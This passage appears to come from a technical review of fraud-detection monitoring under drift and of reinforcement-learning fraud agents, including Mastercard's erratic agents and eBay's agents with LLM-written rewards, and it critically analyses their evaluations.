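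Importance weighting, a standard remedy for biased training data, made the feedback classifier worse. Alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in 2014–15 and to 0.59 in 2013–14, although part of the drop may come from using a different kind of decision tree. Importance weighting reduces the influence of examples that were especially likely to enter the training data. Investigators choose payments because they look fraudulent, so the method gives the least weight to the most suspicious payments.

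This is consistent with the good results of weighting in Prati and de Faria's test, which aimed to measure errors across all payments and therefore needed a representative sample. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues wanted to find the 100 riskiest payments of the day, and a sample full of risky payments is better for that purpose.

### Watching features and scores

While a bank waits for labels, it can at least check whether new payments look different from old ones. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts payments into bands, for example by fraud score:

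PSI = sum over all bands of (n − r) × ln(n / r)

Here n is the share of new payments in a band, and r is the share of payments in that band during a reference period. According to Solozobov, banks typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift.

That limit is far too high for detecting many changes that matter for fraud. If the detector declines 0.44% of payments and that share suddenly doubles, the PSI is only 0.003 when calculated with one band for approved payments and one for declined ones. Ordinary payments dominate the index, while fraud detection depends on the small group with the highest scores.

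*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test, developed at American Express for very large datasets. The test divides the training data, data from a reference period and the new data into small batches. It measures how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, then uses a t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ. The usual alternative, a permutation test, repeats the whole distance calculation many times on shuffled data.

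The batches save so much computation that Tan and colleagues could use 10,000 records with the same computing budget that a permutation test would need for 100. In one experiment, they shifted the averages of 100 features by 0.04 standard deviations. With the same distance measure, the batch test missed 1% of these shifts and the permutation test missed 84%.

No single test worked for every kind of shift. In that experiment, testing each feature separately caught all the shifts in averages but missed more than 90% of the changes in correlations between features. A batch test with another distance measure missed at most 5% of the correlation changes. All the data were simulated from normal distributions, so it is unclear how well the method works on payments. Tan and colleagues also note that, without labels, their method can detect only changes that affect p(x), the distribution of features.

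### A change that features cannot reveal

Suppose that an online shop receives 100,000 orders a month. All its fraud involves laptops or gift cards, and between March and June the thieves switch from one to the other:

| Month | Laptop orders | Fraudulent | Gift card orders | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 140 | 200 | 10 |
| June | 200 | 10 | 200 | 140 |

A model trained in March gives laptop orders a fraud score of 70% and gift card orders 5%. The threshold for declining an order is 20%, so the model declines all the laptop orders and accepts the gift card orders. In March it catches 140 of 150 frauds and turns away 60 genuine customers. In June it catches 10 of 150 frauds and turns away 190 genuine customers.

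The shop sees the same number of orders of each kind, the same scores and the same block rate, so nothing it can observe without labels has changed. The total number of frauds is also the same, so this is a pure change in p(y | x), the probability of fraud given the features. Solozobov's general argument is that every label-free monitoring statistic is calculated from x, so its distribution stays the same if the distribution of x does.

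Genuine customers would rarely switch products in exactly the opposite direction to the thieves. If they did not switch at all, 130 orders would move from laptops to gift cards, but the PSI by product would still be only about 0.002. A shop that knew to track gift cards separately would see those orders rise by 65%.

Solozobov tested monitoring without labels on real payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset, with simulated changes. The fraud model was a logistic regression trained on the first 30 days. Over five later 30-day windows, a monitor combined shifts in the model's scores, shifts in 52 features and the model's uncertainty about its predictions.

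| Simulated change | Model's F1 in the last window | Windows in which the monitor reacted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | – |
| Random noise in three features | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise, and some frauds relabelled as genuine | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, features unchanged | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The monitor reacted to a change that did little harm and missed the one that did the most. In the first window, it reacted to noise that had no real effect on the model, whose F1 was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without. A bank that retrained after every such alarm would often do so unnecessarily.

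Solozobov counted a reaction when the monitor's result differed from its result on the same payments without the simulated change. A bank has no unchanged copy of its payments to compare with, so it could not expect the reported detection rate of five out of five. The zero out of five was certain in advance because the monitor received exactly the same input. The relabelling also made fraud much rarer, which lowers F1 by itself, so it does not closely imitate thieves who change their methods.

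Ordinary change can also keep a monitor's alarm on permanently, so the bank can't use it to detect new problems. In the companion study, Solozobov applied a similar monitor to 1.37 million consumer loans instead of payments, with a model trained on loans from 2008. Without any simulated change, all four of the monitor's measures were above their alarm limits in every year from 2012 to 2018.

### Estimating errors from the model's own scores

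A bank can also use the scores to estimate how many errors the detector is making. If 200 declined payments each have a fraud probability of 70%, about 140 of them should be fraudulent and 60 genuine. The same reasoning gives an estimate of recall:

estimated recall = (sum of probabilities over declined payments) / (sum of probabilities over all payments)

For the shop in March, this is 140 / (140 + 10), or 93%, which is correct. The method can also follow some changes in p(x). If the shop received twice as many laptop orders, each as risky as before, the estimate of caught frauds would correctly double.

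However, the method depends entirely on calibration. In June the scores are the same as in March, so the estimated recall is still 93%, while the true recall is 7%. Smaller calibration errors cause smaller mistakes. For the riskiest payments in Uddin's test of XGBoost, an estimate of precision based on the scores would have been about four percentage points too high.

Prati and de Faria combine the model's scores with the labels that have arrived. A declined payment with a fraud probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a caught fraud and 0.3 of a wrongful decline until its label arrives and replaces the estimate. In simulations without label delay, the error in estimated recall grew almost exactly in proportion to the calibration error of the scores.

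In a test on real card payments, the F1 estimated from the model's raw scores was 0.95, while the true F1 was 0.012. The model had given a high score to every payment it declined, so the estimate counted nearly all of them as caught frauds, although almost all were legitimate.

Prati and de Faria then recalibrated the scores using the available labels, including the 10% of declined-payment labels they had left visible. Estimated recall was on average only one percentage point too low without label delay, but 14 points too low with it. They did not establish why. The simulated delays averaged between 100 and 900 payments. The public sample comes from data with 160,000 payments a day, a rate at which 900 payments take about eight minutes. The method's accuracy with delays of weeks or months is therefore unknown.

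The correction can make an estimate worse. In one simulation, every label eventually arrived, but labels for fraud took longer than labels for genuine cases. Recall calculated from only the available labels was almost right, while the corrected estimate was 5.5 points too high.

### Getting more from early labels

Because only labels can reveal a pure change in p(y | x), a bank that wants earlier warning must make good use of the earliest labels. It can tell from investigators' answers within a day whether alerts have become less precise, but those answers cover only payments that the model already scores as risky. In the shop example, investigators would soon notice that most of the declined laptop orders were genuine, but they would miss the gift card fraud because those orders have low scores.

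Early reports from cardholders can fill part of this gap. If cardholders normally report 30% of frauds within two weeks, and they have reported 45 frauds among payments made two weeks ago, the true number is probably about 150. This method can detect a change in p(y | x) because it uses real outcomes, but it fails if people start to report fraud faster or more slowly. Solozobov lists it as a possible warning sign, along with customer complaints and disagreement between models, but tested none of the three.

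If a bank uses the labels to monitor the overall error rate, its alarm can go off merely because fraud has become more or less common. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, a change in prevalence raised the chance of such a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points. When they tracked errors on fraudulent and genuine payments separately, a change in prevalence caused no extra false alarms.

Even with immediate labels, a bank must see enough frauds to detect a fall in recall. When Prati and de Faria simulated a sudden drop of 20 percentage points, their method detected it in 19% of runs with about 25 frauds after the change, and in 85% with about 250. The card payments from 2013 contained about 300 frauds a day, so 250 would accumulate in less than a day. A shop with five frauds a week would need almost a year.

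## Why did some reinforcement-learning agents decline payments erratically?

A reinforcement-learning agent can react to its own recent record, so its decline rate can change even when the payments do not. At a research workshop in August 2021, Vimal and Wadhwa presented three such agents developed at Mastercard's AI Garage in India. The agents had the same design but different rewards. On the IEEE-CIS online payments, two declined genuine payments at high and erratic rates, while the third seemed steady.

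The project started from four weaknesses of ordinary classifiers: they learn to recognise fraud but not to maximise revenue, fraud patterns change, labels arrive late, and declined payments get no label. The experiments dealt only with the first. Vimal and Wadhwa left the other three for future work, although they drew a conclusion about changing payments.

### How the agents learned

Each agent's state included its running decline rate and missed-fraud rate. Vimal and Wadhwa limited these figures to recent payments because an all-time average would eventually barely change, whatever the agent did. In their introduction, the figures restart with each 500-payment episode, but in their method section, they cover the last 4,000 payments, or eight episodes.

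Each agent used a deep Q-network, a standard neural network for estimating Q-values. After every decision, the agent stored the state, action, reward and next state in a memory of its last 75,000 experiences. It then drew 32 of them at random and adjusted the network to reduce this error:

error = average of [r + γ × max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

The target is the sum of the first two terms, the reward r just received and the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Using an older copy of the network, Q_old, keeps the target from changing with every adjustment. Vimal and Wadhwa refreshed this copy every 25 episodes, or 12,500 payments, and set the discount factor γ to 0.99.

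At first the agent chose every action at random, so it declined about half of all payments. The share of random choices then fell steadily to 1%. At the stated rate, this took about 250,000 of the 413,000 training payments in the IEEE-CIS data. The agent went through the training payments once, in chronological order.

Vimal and Wadhwa ran the same experiment on a public set of European card payments from two days in September 2013, which contains 492 frauds. In both datasets, they trained on the first 70% of payments, used the next 10% to choose thresholds for the classifiers they compared with the agents, and tested on the last 20%. The IEEE-CIS test covered about 118,000 payments over roughly six weeks, and the European test covered the last hours of the second day.

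During testing, the network no longer learned, but its state still included the running figures. Calculating these figures requires the true label of every recent payment, including the declined ones, so the agents had information in the test that they would lack in real use.

### Three ways to reward a decision

Vimal and Wadhwa's own reward has a revenue part and a balance part. The revenue part is based on the issuer's 2% fee and its fraud losses, but it uses the logarithm of the payment amount, so a $1,000 fraud counts only three times as much as a $10 fraud. For payments below $1, the logarithm is negative, which would reward the wrong action, and the paper mentions no exception for such payments.

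The balance part, B, depends on the running decline rate d and missed-fraud rate m:

B = ⅛ × (1 + β²)(1 − d)(1 − m) / [β²(1 − d) + (1 − m)]

B reaches its maximum of 0.125 when both rates are zero. A larger β gives more weight to missed fraud, and the main experiments used β = 0.5. The factor of ⅛ makes the two parts of the reward about equally large over an episode. Vimal and Wadhwa found that this scaling made training more stable, so training was evidently sensitive to the size of the rewards.

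They compared this reward with two earlier ones. Lin, Chen and Qi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, proposed a reward for any task in which one class is rare. The agent gains or loses 1 point on a rare example and λ points on a common one. They set λ to the ratio of rare to common examples, so that both classes carry the same total weight. On images and film reviews, they tried seven values of λ, from a twentieth of this ratio to 20 times it, and the ratio itself worked best. For the IEEE-CIS payments, the ratio is about 0.036.

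The other reward comes from *Q-Credit Card Fraud Detector for Imbalanced Classification using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 conference paper by Zhinin-Vera, Chang and colleagues. It uses the same formula with λ fixed at 0.1, the value that gave the best accuracy on the European card payments. Their agent classified 98.1% of test payments correctly, but approving every payment would have been correct 99.8% of the time.

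| Decision | Revenue agent | Ratio agent (Lin and colleagues' reward) | Fixed-weight agent (Zhinin-Vera and colleagues' reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a genuine payment | +0.02 log A + B | +0.036 | +0.1 |
| Decline a genuine payment | −0.02 log A + B | −0.036 | −0.1 |
| Approve a fraud | −log A + B | −1 | −1 |
| Decline a fraud | +log A + B | +1 | +1 |

Vimal and Wadhwa adopted the earlier formulas but not the training methods that went with them. Lin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.1, and Zhinin-Vera and colleagues used 0.9. Both teams shuffled the training data and ended an episode as soon as the agent missed a rare example, so the agent lost all the later rewards in that episode. The Mastercard experiment therefore tested the three formulas under one set of training choices, which Vimal and Wadhwa had made for their own agent.

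### Results on the online payments

Vimal and Wadhwa report these results for the IEEE-CIS test period:

| Model | Payments approved | Precision | Recall | F1 | Genuine payments declined | Fraud approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue agent | 97.5% | 48% | 35% | 41% | $146,196 | $481,757 |
| Ratio agent | 95.5% | 32% | 41% | 36% | $651,355 | $391,945 |
| Fixed-weight agent | 93.1% | 23% | 47% | 31% | $1,479,935 | $323,505 |
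| XGBoost | 97.5% | 58% | 43% | 49% | $243,880 | $385,909 |

Based on these figures, the average decline rate is about 1.3% for the revenue agent, 3.2% for the ratio agent, 5.5% for the fixed-weight agent and 1.1% for XGBoost.

Vimal and Wadhwa also chart the decline rates from episode to episode. They write that the ratio and fixed-weight agents "behave erratically with high decline rates" compared with the revenue agent and XGBoost, and warn that such agents may perform badly when payments change or new types of fraud appear. The warning is a conjecture, because they do not quantify the swings in decline rates and no experiment introduced a new type of fraud.

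XGBoost approved the same share of payments as the revenue agent and caught more fraud. Vimal and Wadhwa attribute its lead to having all the training data at once. By the end of training, the agent's memory held only the last 75,000 payments. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Han and Wu, 2026) still describes boosted trees such as XGBoost as hard to beat on these data. The revenue agent did slightly better than a similar neural network trained as a classifier, which had an F1 of 38%.

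Differences in strictness may explain most of the revenue agent's large F1 lead over the other two agents. Vimal and Wadhwa also trained a stricter version of the revenue agent, with β = 3, and its results were nearly equal to those of the similarly strict ratio agent. The stricter revenue agent approved 96.0% of payments, with a recall of 41% and an F1 of 38%, while the ratio agent approved 95.5%, with the same recall and an F1 of 36%.

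Which agent is best also depends on how much a wrongful decline costs. Vimal and Wadhwa do not calculate the issuer's profit, but it can be worked out from their dollar figures and the 2% fee by subtracting approved fraud from the fees on approved genuine payments. On this measure, the issuer would lose least, about $40,000, with the fixed-weight agent, which has the highest decline rate. It would lose about $78,000 with XGBoost, $92,000 with the ratio agent and $172,000 with the revenue agent.

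This calculation leaves out customers who stop using the card after a wrongful decline. If each wrongly declined dollar costs the issuer another 10 cents, the revenue agent does as well as the fixed-weight agent. XGBoost is the best of the four when this added cost is between about 3 and 96 cents.

### Results on the European card payments

On the European data, the F1 score was 79% for the revenue agent, 80.3% for the ratio agent, 54% for the fixed-weight agent and 81.9% for XGBoost. The reported rates imply that the test set contained only 75 frauds. The revenue agent caught 57 of them, XGBoost 54, the ratio agent 51 and the fixed-weight agent 28.

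The revenue agent declined $1,398 of genuine payments, compared with $25,691 for the ratio agent and $25,693 for XGBoost. Almost the whole difference seems to come from one very large purchase, which the revenue agent approved. The largest payment in the dataset is $25,691.16, according to Zhinin-Vera and colleagues, and the ratio agent's precision of 98% implies that it declined just one genuine payment. The revenue agent declined about 12 genuine payments, more than either of the others.

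The fixed-weight agent declined no genuine payments on these data, although it was the strictest agent on IEEE-CIS. Its reward did not always lead to erratic behaviour.

### Do the reward weights explain the high decline rates?

An obvious explanation is that the two earlier rewards punish missed fraud more heavily, which makes the agents decline more. The formulas make it possible to check this, although Vimal and Wadhwa do not do so. Suppose that a payment has fraud probability p, and set aside the balance part and any effect on later rewards. For the ratio and fixed-weight agents, the expected rewards are:

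approve: (1 − p)λ − p

decline: p − (1 − p)λ

Declining is better when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). For the revenue agent, the logarithm of the amount cancels out, and 0.02 replaces λ.

| Agent | Should decline when p exceeds | Payments it declined on IEEE-CIS |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue agent | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Ratio agent | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Fixed-weight agent | 9.1% | 6.9% |

The revenue agent had the lowest break-even point, so it should have declined the most payments, and the fixed-weight agent should have declined the fewest. The actual order was the reverse, so the reward weights alone cannot explain the high decline rates.

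Ignoring later rewards is reasonable because the agent's decision does not affect the next payment. In that case, if all classes carry equal rewards, the policy that collects the most reward is also the most accurate classifier, according to *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

The balance part hardly changes the result. With running figures over 4,000 payments, one wrongful decline lowers B by about 0.00001 for each later payment. For a $100 payment, the discounted total of these reductions is less than 1% of the reward the agent loses through the revenue part. The effect would be larger if the figures restarted with every episode, because each decision would then change them more.

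The revenue agent was also more lenient than its reward justified. If it had declined every payment with a fraud probability above 2.0%, less than 2.0% of the payments it approved should have been fraudulent, but 2.29% were. This suggests that the agent had not learned the best policy for its reward.

The weights partly explain why some agents declined more European payments than others. The break-even points on these payments are 0.17% for the ratio agent, 2.0% for the revenue agent and 9.1% for the fixed-weight agent, so the ratio agent should have declined the most and the fixed-weight agent the fewest. The fixed-weight agent did decline the fewest, but the ratio agent declined fewer than the revenue agent.

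### Could the agents have reacted to their own record?

The running figures can create a feedback loop. Suppose an agent declines an extra half a percentage point of genuine payments for each point its running decline rate rises. If the rate rises by one point for some outside reason, the agent's reaction adds half a point, then a quarter, and so on, until the total rise is two points. If the agent added more than one point for each point of increase, the decline rate would keep climbing until something else limited it.

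These figures were of little use to the ratio and fixed-weight agents, because their rewards do not depend on them. The figures could at most hint at a recent change in fraud. But the network still received them as inputs and could have learned accidental patterns from them. For example, the decline rate fell from about 50% to a few per cent during training because the agent made fewer random choices. Later, the memory contained only experiences with low decline rates. If the rate then rose during testing, the network would have had no recent training on states with higher decline rates.

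This could explain why the two agents were erratic while XGBoost, which does not use the running figures, was not. It does not explain why the revenue agent was steadier, because that agent received the same figures and the balance part added very little incentive to keep them low. Vimal and Wadhwa do not report testing the explanation, which they could have done by holding both figures constant and running the trained agents again. If the swings had disappeared, feedback would have been the cause.

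### Unstable training

Q-networks can change their decisions a great deal during training without getting better. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in agents that play Atari video games. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. In Pong, each update still changed it in about 5% of states after performance had levelled off. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that an update based on a small batch of experiences also alters the network's outputs for states outside the batch.

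An agent is more likely to switch erratically between approving and declining payments when the two actions have nearly the same Q-value. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the game Seaquest, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the value of a state was about 15. When the gap is that small, a small error in the network can change which action the agent chooses.

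The fraud agents had the same problem. For the fixed-weight agent, the reward for approving a genuine payment is 0.2 higher than for declining it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards from later payments could add up to about 13, so the network has to estimate the total precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.2. With Lin and colleagues' discount factor of 0.1, later rewards would add only about a ninth of an average reward, so the effect of the current decision would be easy to detect.

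Other training choices probably made the problem worse. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.005. That is 20 times Lin and colleagues' rate and 25 times the rate Vimal and Wadhwa used for their own neural classifier. Training was also short. On IEEE-CIS, Vimal and Wadhwa refreshed the older copy of the network only about 33 times, and each refresh lets the Q-values reflect one more future payment. When training stopped, the Q-values were probably still below a third of the size they would have reached with enough training.

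Unstable training can't directly cause swings during the test, because the network no longer changed by then. But it can affect which network was tested. If training had stopped a few updates earlier, the same agent might have declined noticeably more or fewer payments. This could explain why the order of the decline rates was the reverse of what we would expect from the rewards. It doesn't explain why those two agents in particular were erratic, however, because the revenue agent's two Q-values for a $100 payment were even closer together relative to their size.

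### Would the same agents turn out differently a second time?

Vimal and Wadhwa report one result for each agent and mention no repeated training runs. Training involves chance, since the network starts with random parameters, and the agent explores at random and learns from random batches drawn from its memory. Differences between the three agents could therefore come from chance as well as from the rewards.

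Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance varies between runs by training a deep Q-network 100 times on each of five Atari games with identical settings. On average across the games, a run at the 5th percentile scored 11% on their scale, and a run at the 95th percentile scored 28%. In their experiments with ordinary image classifiers, the gap between the same percentiles was at most 5 percentage points.

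Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents with similar scores can behave differently, and warn that an apparent improvement from a new reward may be due to chance in training. Two training runs of a fraud agent, for example, could have similar F1 scores but decline different customers' payments.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards, with three training runs each, by measuring how strongly an agent's actions depended on its stated reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with one reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the other. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards, so comparing a single run of each could have made either reward look better.

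Even a few repetitions may not be enough to compare agents reliably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of an Atari benchmark in which comparisons based on five runs per game showed a false improvement more than half the time. Approving payments is simpler than playing Atari games, so results could vary less between runs. But one run per reward is too few to tell whether the fixed-weight agent would usually be the strictest of the three.

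### How much of the swing could be sampling noise?

An agent with a perfectly constant policy would still show a changing decline rate, because each episode contains different payments. Vimal and Wadhwa give no margin of error, but a simple formula provides one. If an agent declines a share q of n payments and each decision is independent, the standard error is:

standard error = √(q(1 − q) / n)

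For a rate of 4%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points over 500 payments and 0.3 points over 4,000. About 95% of results should fall within two standard errors, which means between 2.2% and 5.8% for a single episode of 500 payments and between 3.4% and 4.6% for 4,000. Swings of two points in the chart could therefore be chance if the running figures are described correctly as covering single episodes, but not if they cover 4,000 payments.

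The real noise is probably larger because payments are not independent. If one customer tries the same purchase five times, the agent may decline all five.

Sampling noise also grows with the decline rate. Over one episode, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points for the revenue agent, which declines 1.3% of payments on average, and about 1.0 percentage point for the fixed-weight agent, which declines 5.5%. The fixed-weight agent's curve would therefore fluctuate about twice as much even if both policies were equally steady.

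Strict agents may also react more to real changes in the payments. An agent that declines 7% of all payments declines many that look only slightly unusual, so a small shift in ordinary shopping can push more payments over its limit. The same shift has little effect on an agent that declines only the most suspicious payments. Uddin's results for XGBoost on the same part of the dataset show that the payments did vary during these weeks. A fairer comparison would have lowered XGBoost's threshold until it declined 5.5% of genuine payments, then checked whether its rate became erratic too.

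The most likely explanation is that unstable training happened to give the two agents high decline rates, which then made ordinary variation look larger. Feedback from the running figures may have added to the swings. This remains a guess without repeated runs or the size of the swings.

### Was the revenue agent robust?

Vimal and Wadhwa conclude that the revenue agent "has proved to be robust against any such distribution change". They are referring to changes in the number of frauds per episode, which they plot for both datasets. An average IEEE-CIS episode contains about 17 frauds, and chance alone would usually produce between 9 and 25. The European test averages fewer than one fraud per episode. The variation in these counts is therefore not evidence that the nature of fraud changed.

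The experiment did not introduce a new fraud method or check whether the link between features and fraud had shifted, although these kinds of change most threaten a detector. Each dataset had a single test period, which lasted only hours for the European dataset. Later agents, such as eBay's, have been run on months of real payments.

An agent can also keep its decline rate steady by declining very few payments. If it approved everything, the rate would be constant at zero. The revenue agent missed 65% of the frauds in the IEEE-CIS test and 79% of the stolen money. Each episode has about 17 frauds, so the agent's missed-fraud rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and even a substantial rise in that rate could go unnoticed from one episode to the next.

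Vimal and Wadhwa were considering online training, in which an agent keeps learning from new payments, when they made the claim about robustness. Their test used a frozen network, so it did not measure robustness under online training. They suggest that a modified agent could learn from streaming payments without needing to be retrained, but any instability in its training would then affect real customers.

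## Do later reinforcement-learning agents hold up over months of real payments?

The Mastercard agents were tested on at most six weeks of new payments. Researchers have tested three other agents on three to six months of later payments, and each did better overall than the system they compared it with. None of these three tests shows whether the agent's decline rate stayed steady.

### Choosing a threshold every hour

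In *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020), a classifier gives each card payment a score from 1 to 99. The agent only sets the alert threshold, choosing a value between 56 and 66 once an hour. Every payment that scores above the threshold triggers an alert. The bank can process 500 alerts a day and drops the rest, so if the agent sets low thresholds all morning, the bank may have no capacity left by evening.

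Shen and Kurshan used about 724,000 card payments from 2016, training the agent on March to September and testing it on October to December. Over the three test months, the agent's net savings (the value of the fraud caught minus the value of the fraud missed) were $334,158, about 5% more than the best fixed threshold achieved.

A bank could have gained much of this benefit without an agent. The best threshold was 63 in March but 60 in September. Keeping it at 63 would have saved the bank $296,710 in the test period, while moving it to 60 would have saved $317,247, about $20,500 more. The hourly agent added another $16,900.

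Net savings exclude false alarms, so they don't show how many genuine customers received alerts. The fraud rate was also steady that year, at between 1.4% and 1.8% of payments every month.

### A claim of adaptation from two days of data

Qayoom et al. (2024), in *A novel approach for credit card fraud transaction detection*, write that their deep Q-network adapts as payment patterns change, without further manual training. They used the public European card data, which cover only two days, and report no test on later payments. Their evidence is accuracy during training, which reached 94.0% on the training data and 97.1% on the validation data. Both figures are below the 99.8% accuracy of approving every payment.

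The reward as described depends on how unusual a payment is compared with the previous 30, not on whether it was fraudulent, so an agent could collect more of it without catching more fraud.

### eBay's first agent

The longest test is in *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of eBay's agent with the same two checkpoints, before and after authorization.

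The agent's state consists mainly of fraud scores from eBay's classifiers. A small neural network turns this state into a probability of blocking the payment. The training method, REINFORCE, raises an action's probability more when the reward that followed it was larger.

Unlike the Mastercard agents, this one receives no running record of its own decisions. If the network and thresholds stay fixed, the same scores always lead to the same decision, so the feedback loop suspected at Mastercard cannot arise. The agent works much like a second classifier on top of the first ones, and its reliability over time depends heavily on how reliable their scores remain.

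The designers began with a reward written by people. It sets a required precision α for each checkpoint and gives these points for a payment of A dollars:

block a fraud: +(1 − α) × A

block a genuine payment: −α × A

let a payment through: 0

If the payment has fraud probability p, blocking it earns (p − α) × A on average, which is positive exactly when p is above α.

Qu and colleagues then used a language model to search for better reward functions. In each of about 60 rounds, the model wrote about ten reward functions as code. The researchers trained a new agent with each function and gave the language model the results before the next round. The language model never judged payments itself. The researchers tried three language models, with and without human-written reward functions as examples.

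They trained the agents on two weeks of payments. The first test gave these figures for dollar-weighted precision, with ranges covering the three language models:

| Target recall | Production model | Agents, rewards written with examples | Agents, rewards written without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.57% | 73.41–73.74% | 72.71–73.27% |
| 85% | 58.79% | 69.87–71.70% | 65.42–69.62% |
| 90% | 51.27% | 55.90–58.00% | 53.65–57.42% |

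The long test ran the same agents from November 2023 to April 2024. Averaged over the three language models, the charted results show that the agents continued to outperform the production model at similar recall. Qu and colleagues conclude that eBay could use such an agent without frequent retraining.

A steady lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because both systems could lose precision together.

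### Learning from payments that eBay blocked

The first agent learned only from approved payments because blocked payments have no fraud label. In their November 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues added blocked payments to the training data. The data, all from February 2026, contained 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked payments.

For each target recall, the researchers compared the new two-stream agent with a labels-only agent that reproduced the 2025 method. A newer language model, with about 27 billion parameters, wrote ten rewards in each of 40 rounds. The researchers used payments from March to choose the best reward.

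For labelled payments, the winning reward gives 2 points per unit of dollar weight for blocking a fraud, −3 for blocking a genuine payment and −2 for missing a fraud. At the second checkpoint, blocking therefore has the higher expected reward when the fraud probability exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The code also limits every reward to between −2 and 2 points, so above a certain size, a payment's amount no longer affects the reward, although eBay measures success in dollars.

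For blocked payments, the language model could use 14 signals, including scores from two older generations of classifiers. Its final reward uses only the newest classifier's main score and the type of buyer. Each buyer type has its own threshold, such as 0.70 for established customers and 0.45 for guests without an account. The agent earns points for blocking payments that score above the threshold and for passing those that score below it.

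The first checkpoint adds a bonus for every block to encourage early decisions. Based on the code, this bonus makes blocking the better choice even for scores about 0.2 below the threshold, so a guest's payment can be worth blocking at a score of about 0.25.

This reward can teach the agent to follow the newest classifier on risky payments, but it can't reveal where that classifier is wrong. If the classifier gives a new kind of fraud a low score, the reward encourages the agent to let that fraud through. Qu and colleagues warn against treating these rewards as real fraud labels.

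### Results from April to July 2026

The test period came after both training and the choice of reward. Over the four months together, dollar-weighted precision was as follows:

| Target recall | Production model | Labels-only agent | Two-stream agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.09% | 50.41% | 55.15% |
| 85% | 39.95% | 44.00% | 46.36% |
| 90% | 29.91% | 32.95% | 35.92% |

At 80% recall, the production model blocked about $112 of genuine purchases for every $100 of fraud it stopped, while the two-stream agent blocked about $81.

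The separate months look less favourable. These are the differences from the production model, in percentage points of precision:

| Agent and target recall | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream, 80% | +0.99 | +3.51 | +1.43 | −0.62 |
| Two-stream, 85% | +7.08 | +1.68 | +3.46 | +1.32 |
| Two-stream, 90% | +9.54 | +4.54 | +3.53 | +6.06 |
| Labels-only, 80% | −1.81 | +2.51 | −0.48 | −5.39 |
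| Labels-only, 85% | +4.25 | +6.96 | +4.61 | −3.65 |
| Labels-only, 90% | +11.62 | +5.90 | +10.76 | +2.25 |

At 80% recall, the labels-only agent did worse than the production model in three of the four months. The 2025 method had led throughout its own long test, but that did not guarantee a lead in other periods.

At the 90% recall target, the labels-only agent beat the two-stream agent in every month except July. But raising the target from 85% to 90% cut the share of blocked fraud that the labels-only agent stopped before authorization from 81.6% to 12.5% over the whole period. The two-stream agent did most of its blocking before authorization at all three targets.

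Both agents' performance collapsed in May. At 80% recall, the two-stream agent's precision fell from 62.26% in April to 22.78% in May, and the production model's fell from 61.27% to 19.27%. In May the two-stream agent turned away $3.39 of genuine purchases for each dollar of fraud it stopped. That was a useful improvement on the production model's $4.19, but much worse than the agent's own $0.61 in April.

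Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues trained each agent three times and say the results were stable, but they don't report how much the monthly figures varied between runs.

The labels also affect the comparison. Unless eBay let some risky payments through on purpose, the test could include only payments that its live system had approved. This would put the production model at a disadvantage, because the test would leave out the fraud it catches most reliably.

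Qu and colleagues counted fraud reports received by September 1. Payments from late July had only about a month to produce a chargeback, so some fraudulent ones were probably still labeled genuine. The February payments used for training had six months. If eBay had started using the agent on April 1, it would have had only one to two months of reports on those payments to train on.

### Why the four-month gain exceeds every monthly gain

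At 80% recall, the two-stream agent led by 8.06 points over all four months but by no more than 3.51 points in any single month. This is possible because the monthly results use a separate threshold for each month, while the four-month result uses one threshold throughout.

Suppose that an easy month and a hard month each bring $100 of fraud, and that two detectors perform equally well within each month:

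| Fraud caught | Genuine purchases blocked in the easy month | Genuine purchases blocked in the hard month |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | $20 | $150 |
| $80 | $40 | $320 |
| $90 | $80 | $600 |

At 80% recall in each month, both detectors have a precision of 67% in the easy month and 20% in the hard one. If each detector instead used a single threshold for both months, both would have an overall recall of 80%, but their overall precision would differ. One detector's scores run high in the hard month, so it would catch $70 of fraud in the easy month and $90 in the hard month, while blocking $620 of genuine purchases, for an overall precision of 21%. The other would catch $90 in the easy month and $70 in the hard month, while blocking $230 of genuine purchases, for an overall precision of 41%.

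The eBay agent may have gained in the same way, by blocking relatively little in months when fraud was hard to separate from genuine purchases. That would be an advantage for a shop that seldom changes its thresholds.

Another possible explanation is how Qu and colleagues measured precision. They tried a limited set of thresholds and took the first result at or above the target recall. If an agent overshot the target in one month, its precision would look too low that month. Between 80% and 85% recall, the two-stream agent lost almost two points of precision for each extra point of recall, so even a small overshoot would noticeably lower its measured precision.

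### Thresholds chosen after the fact

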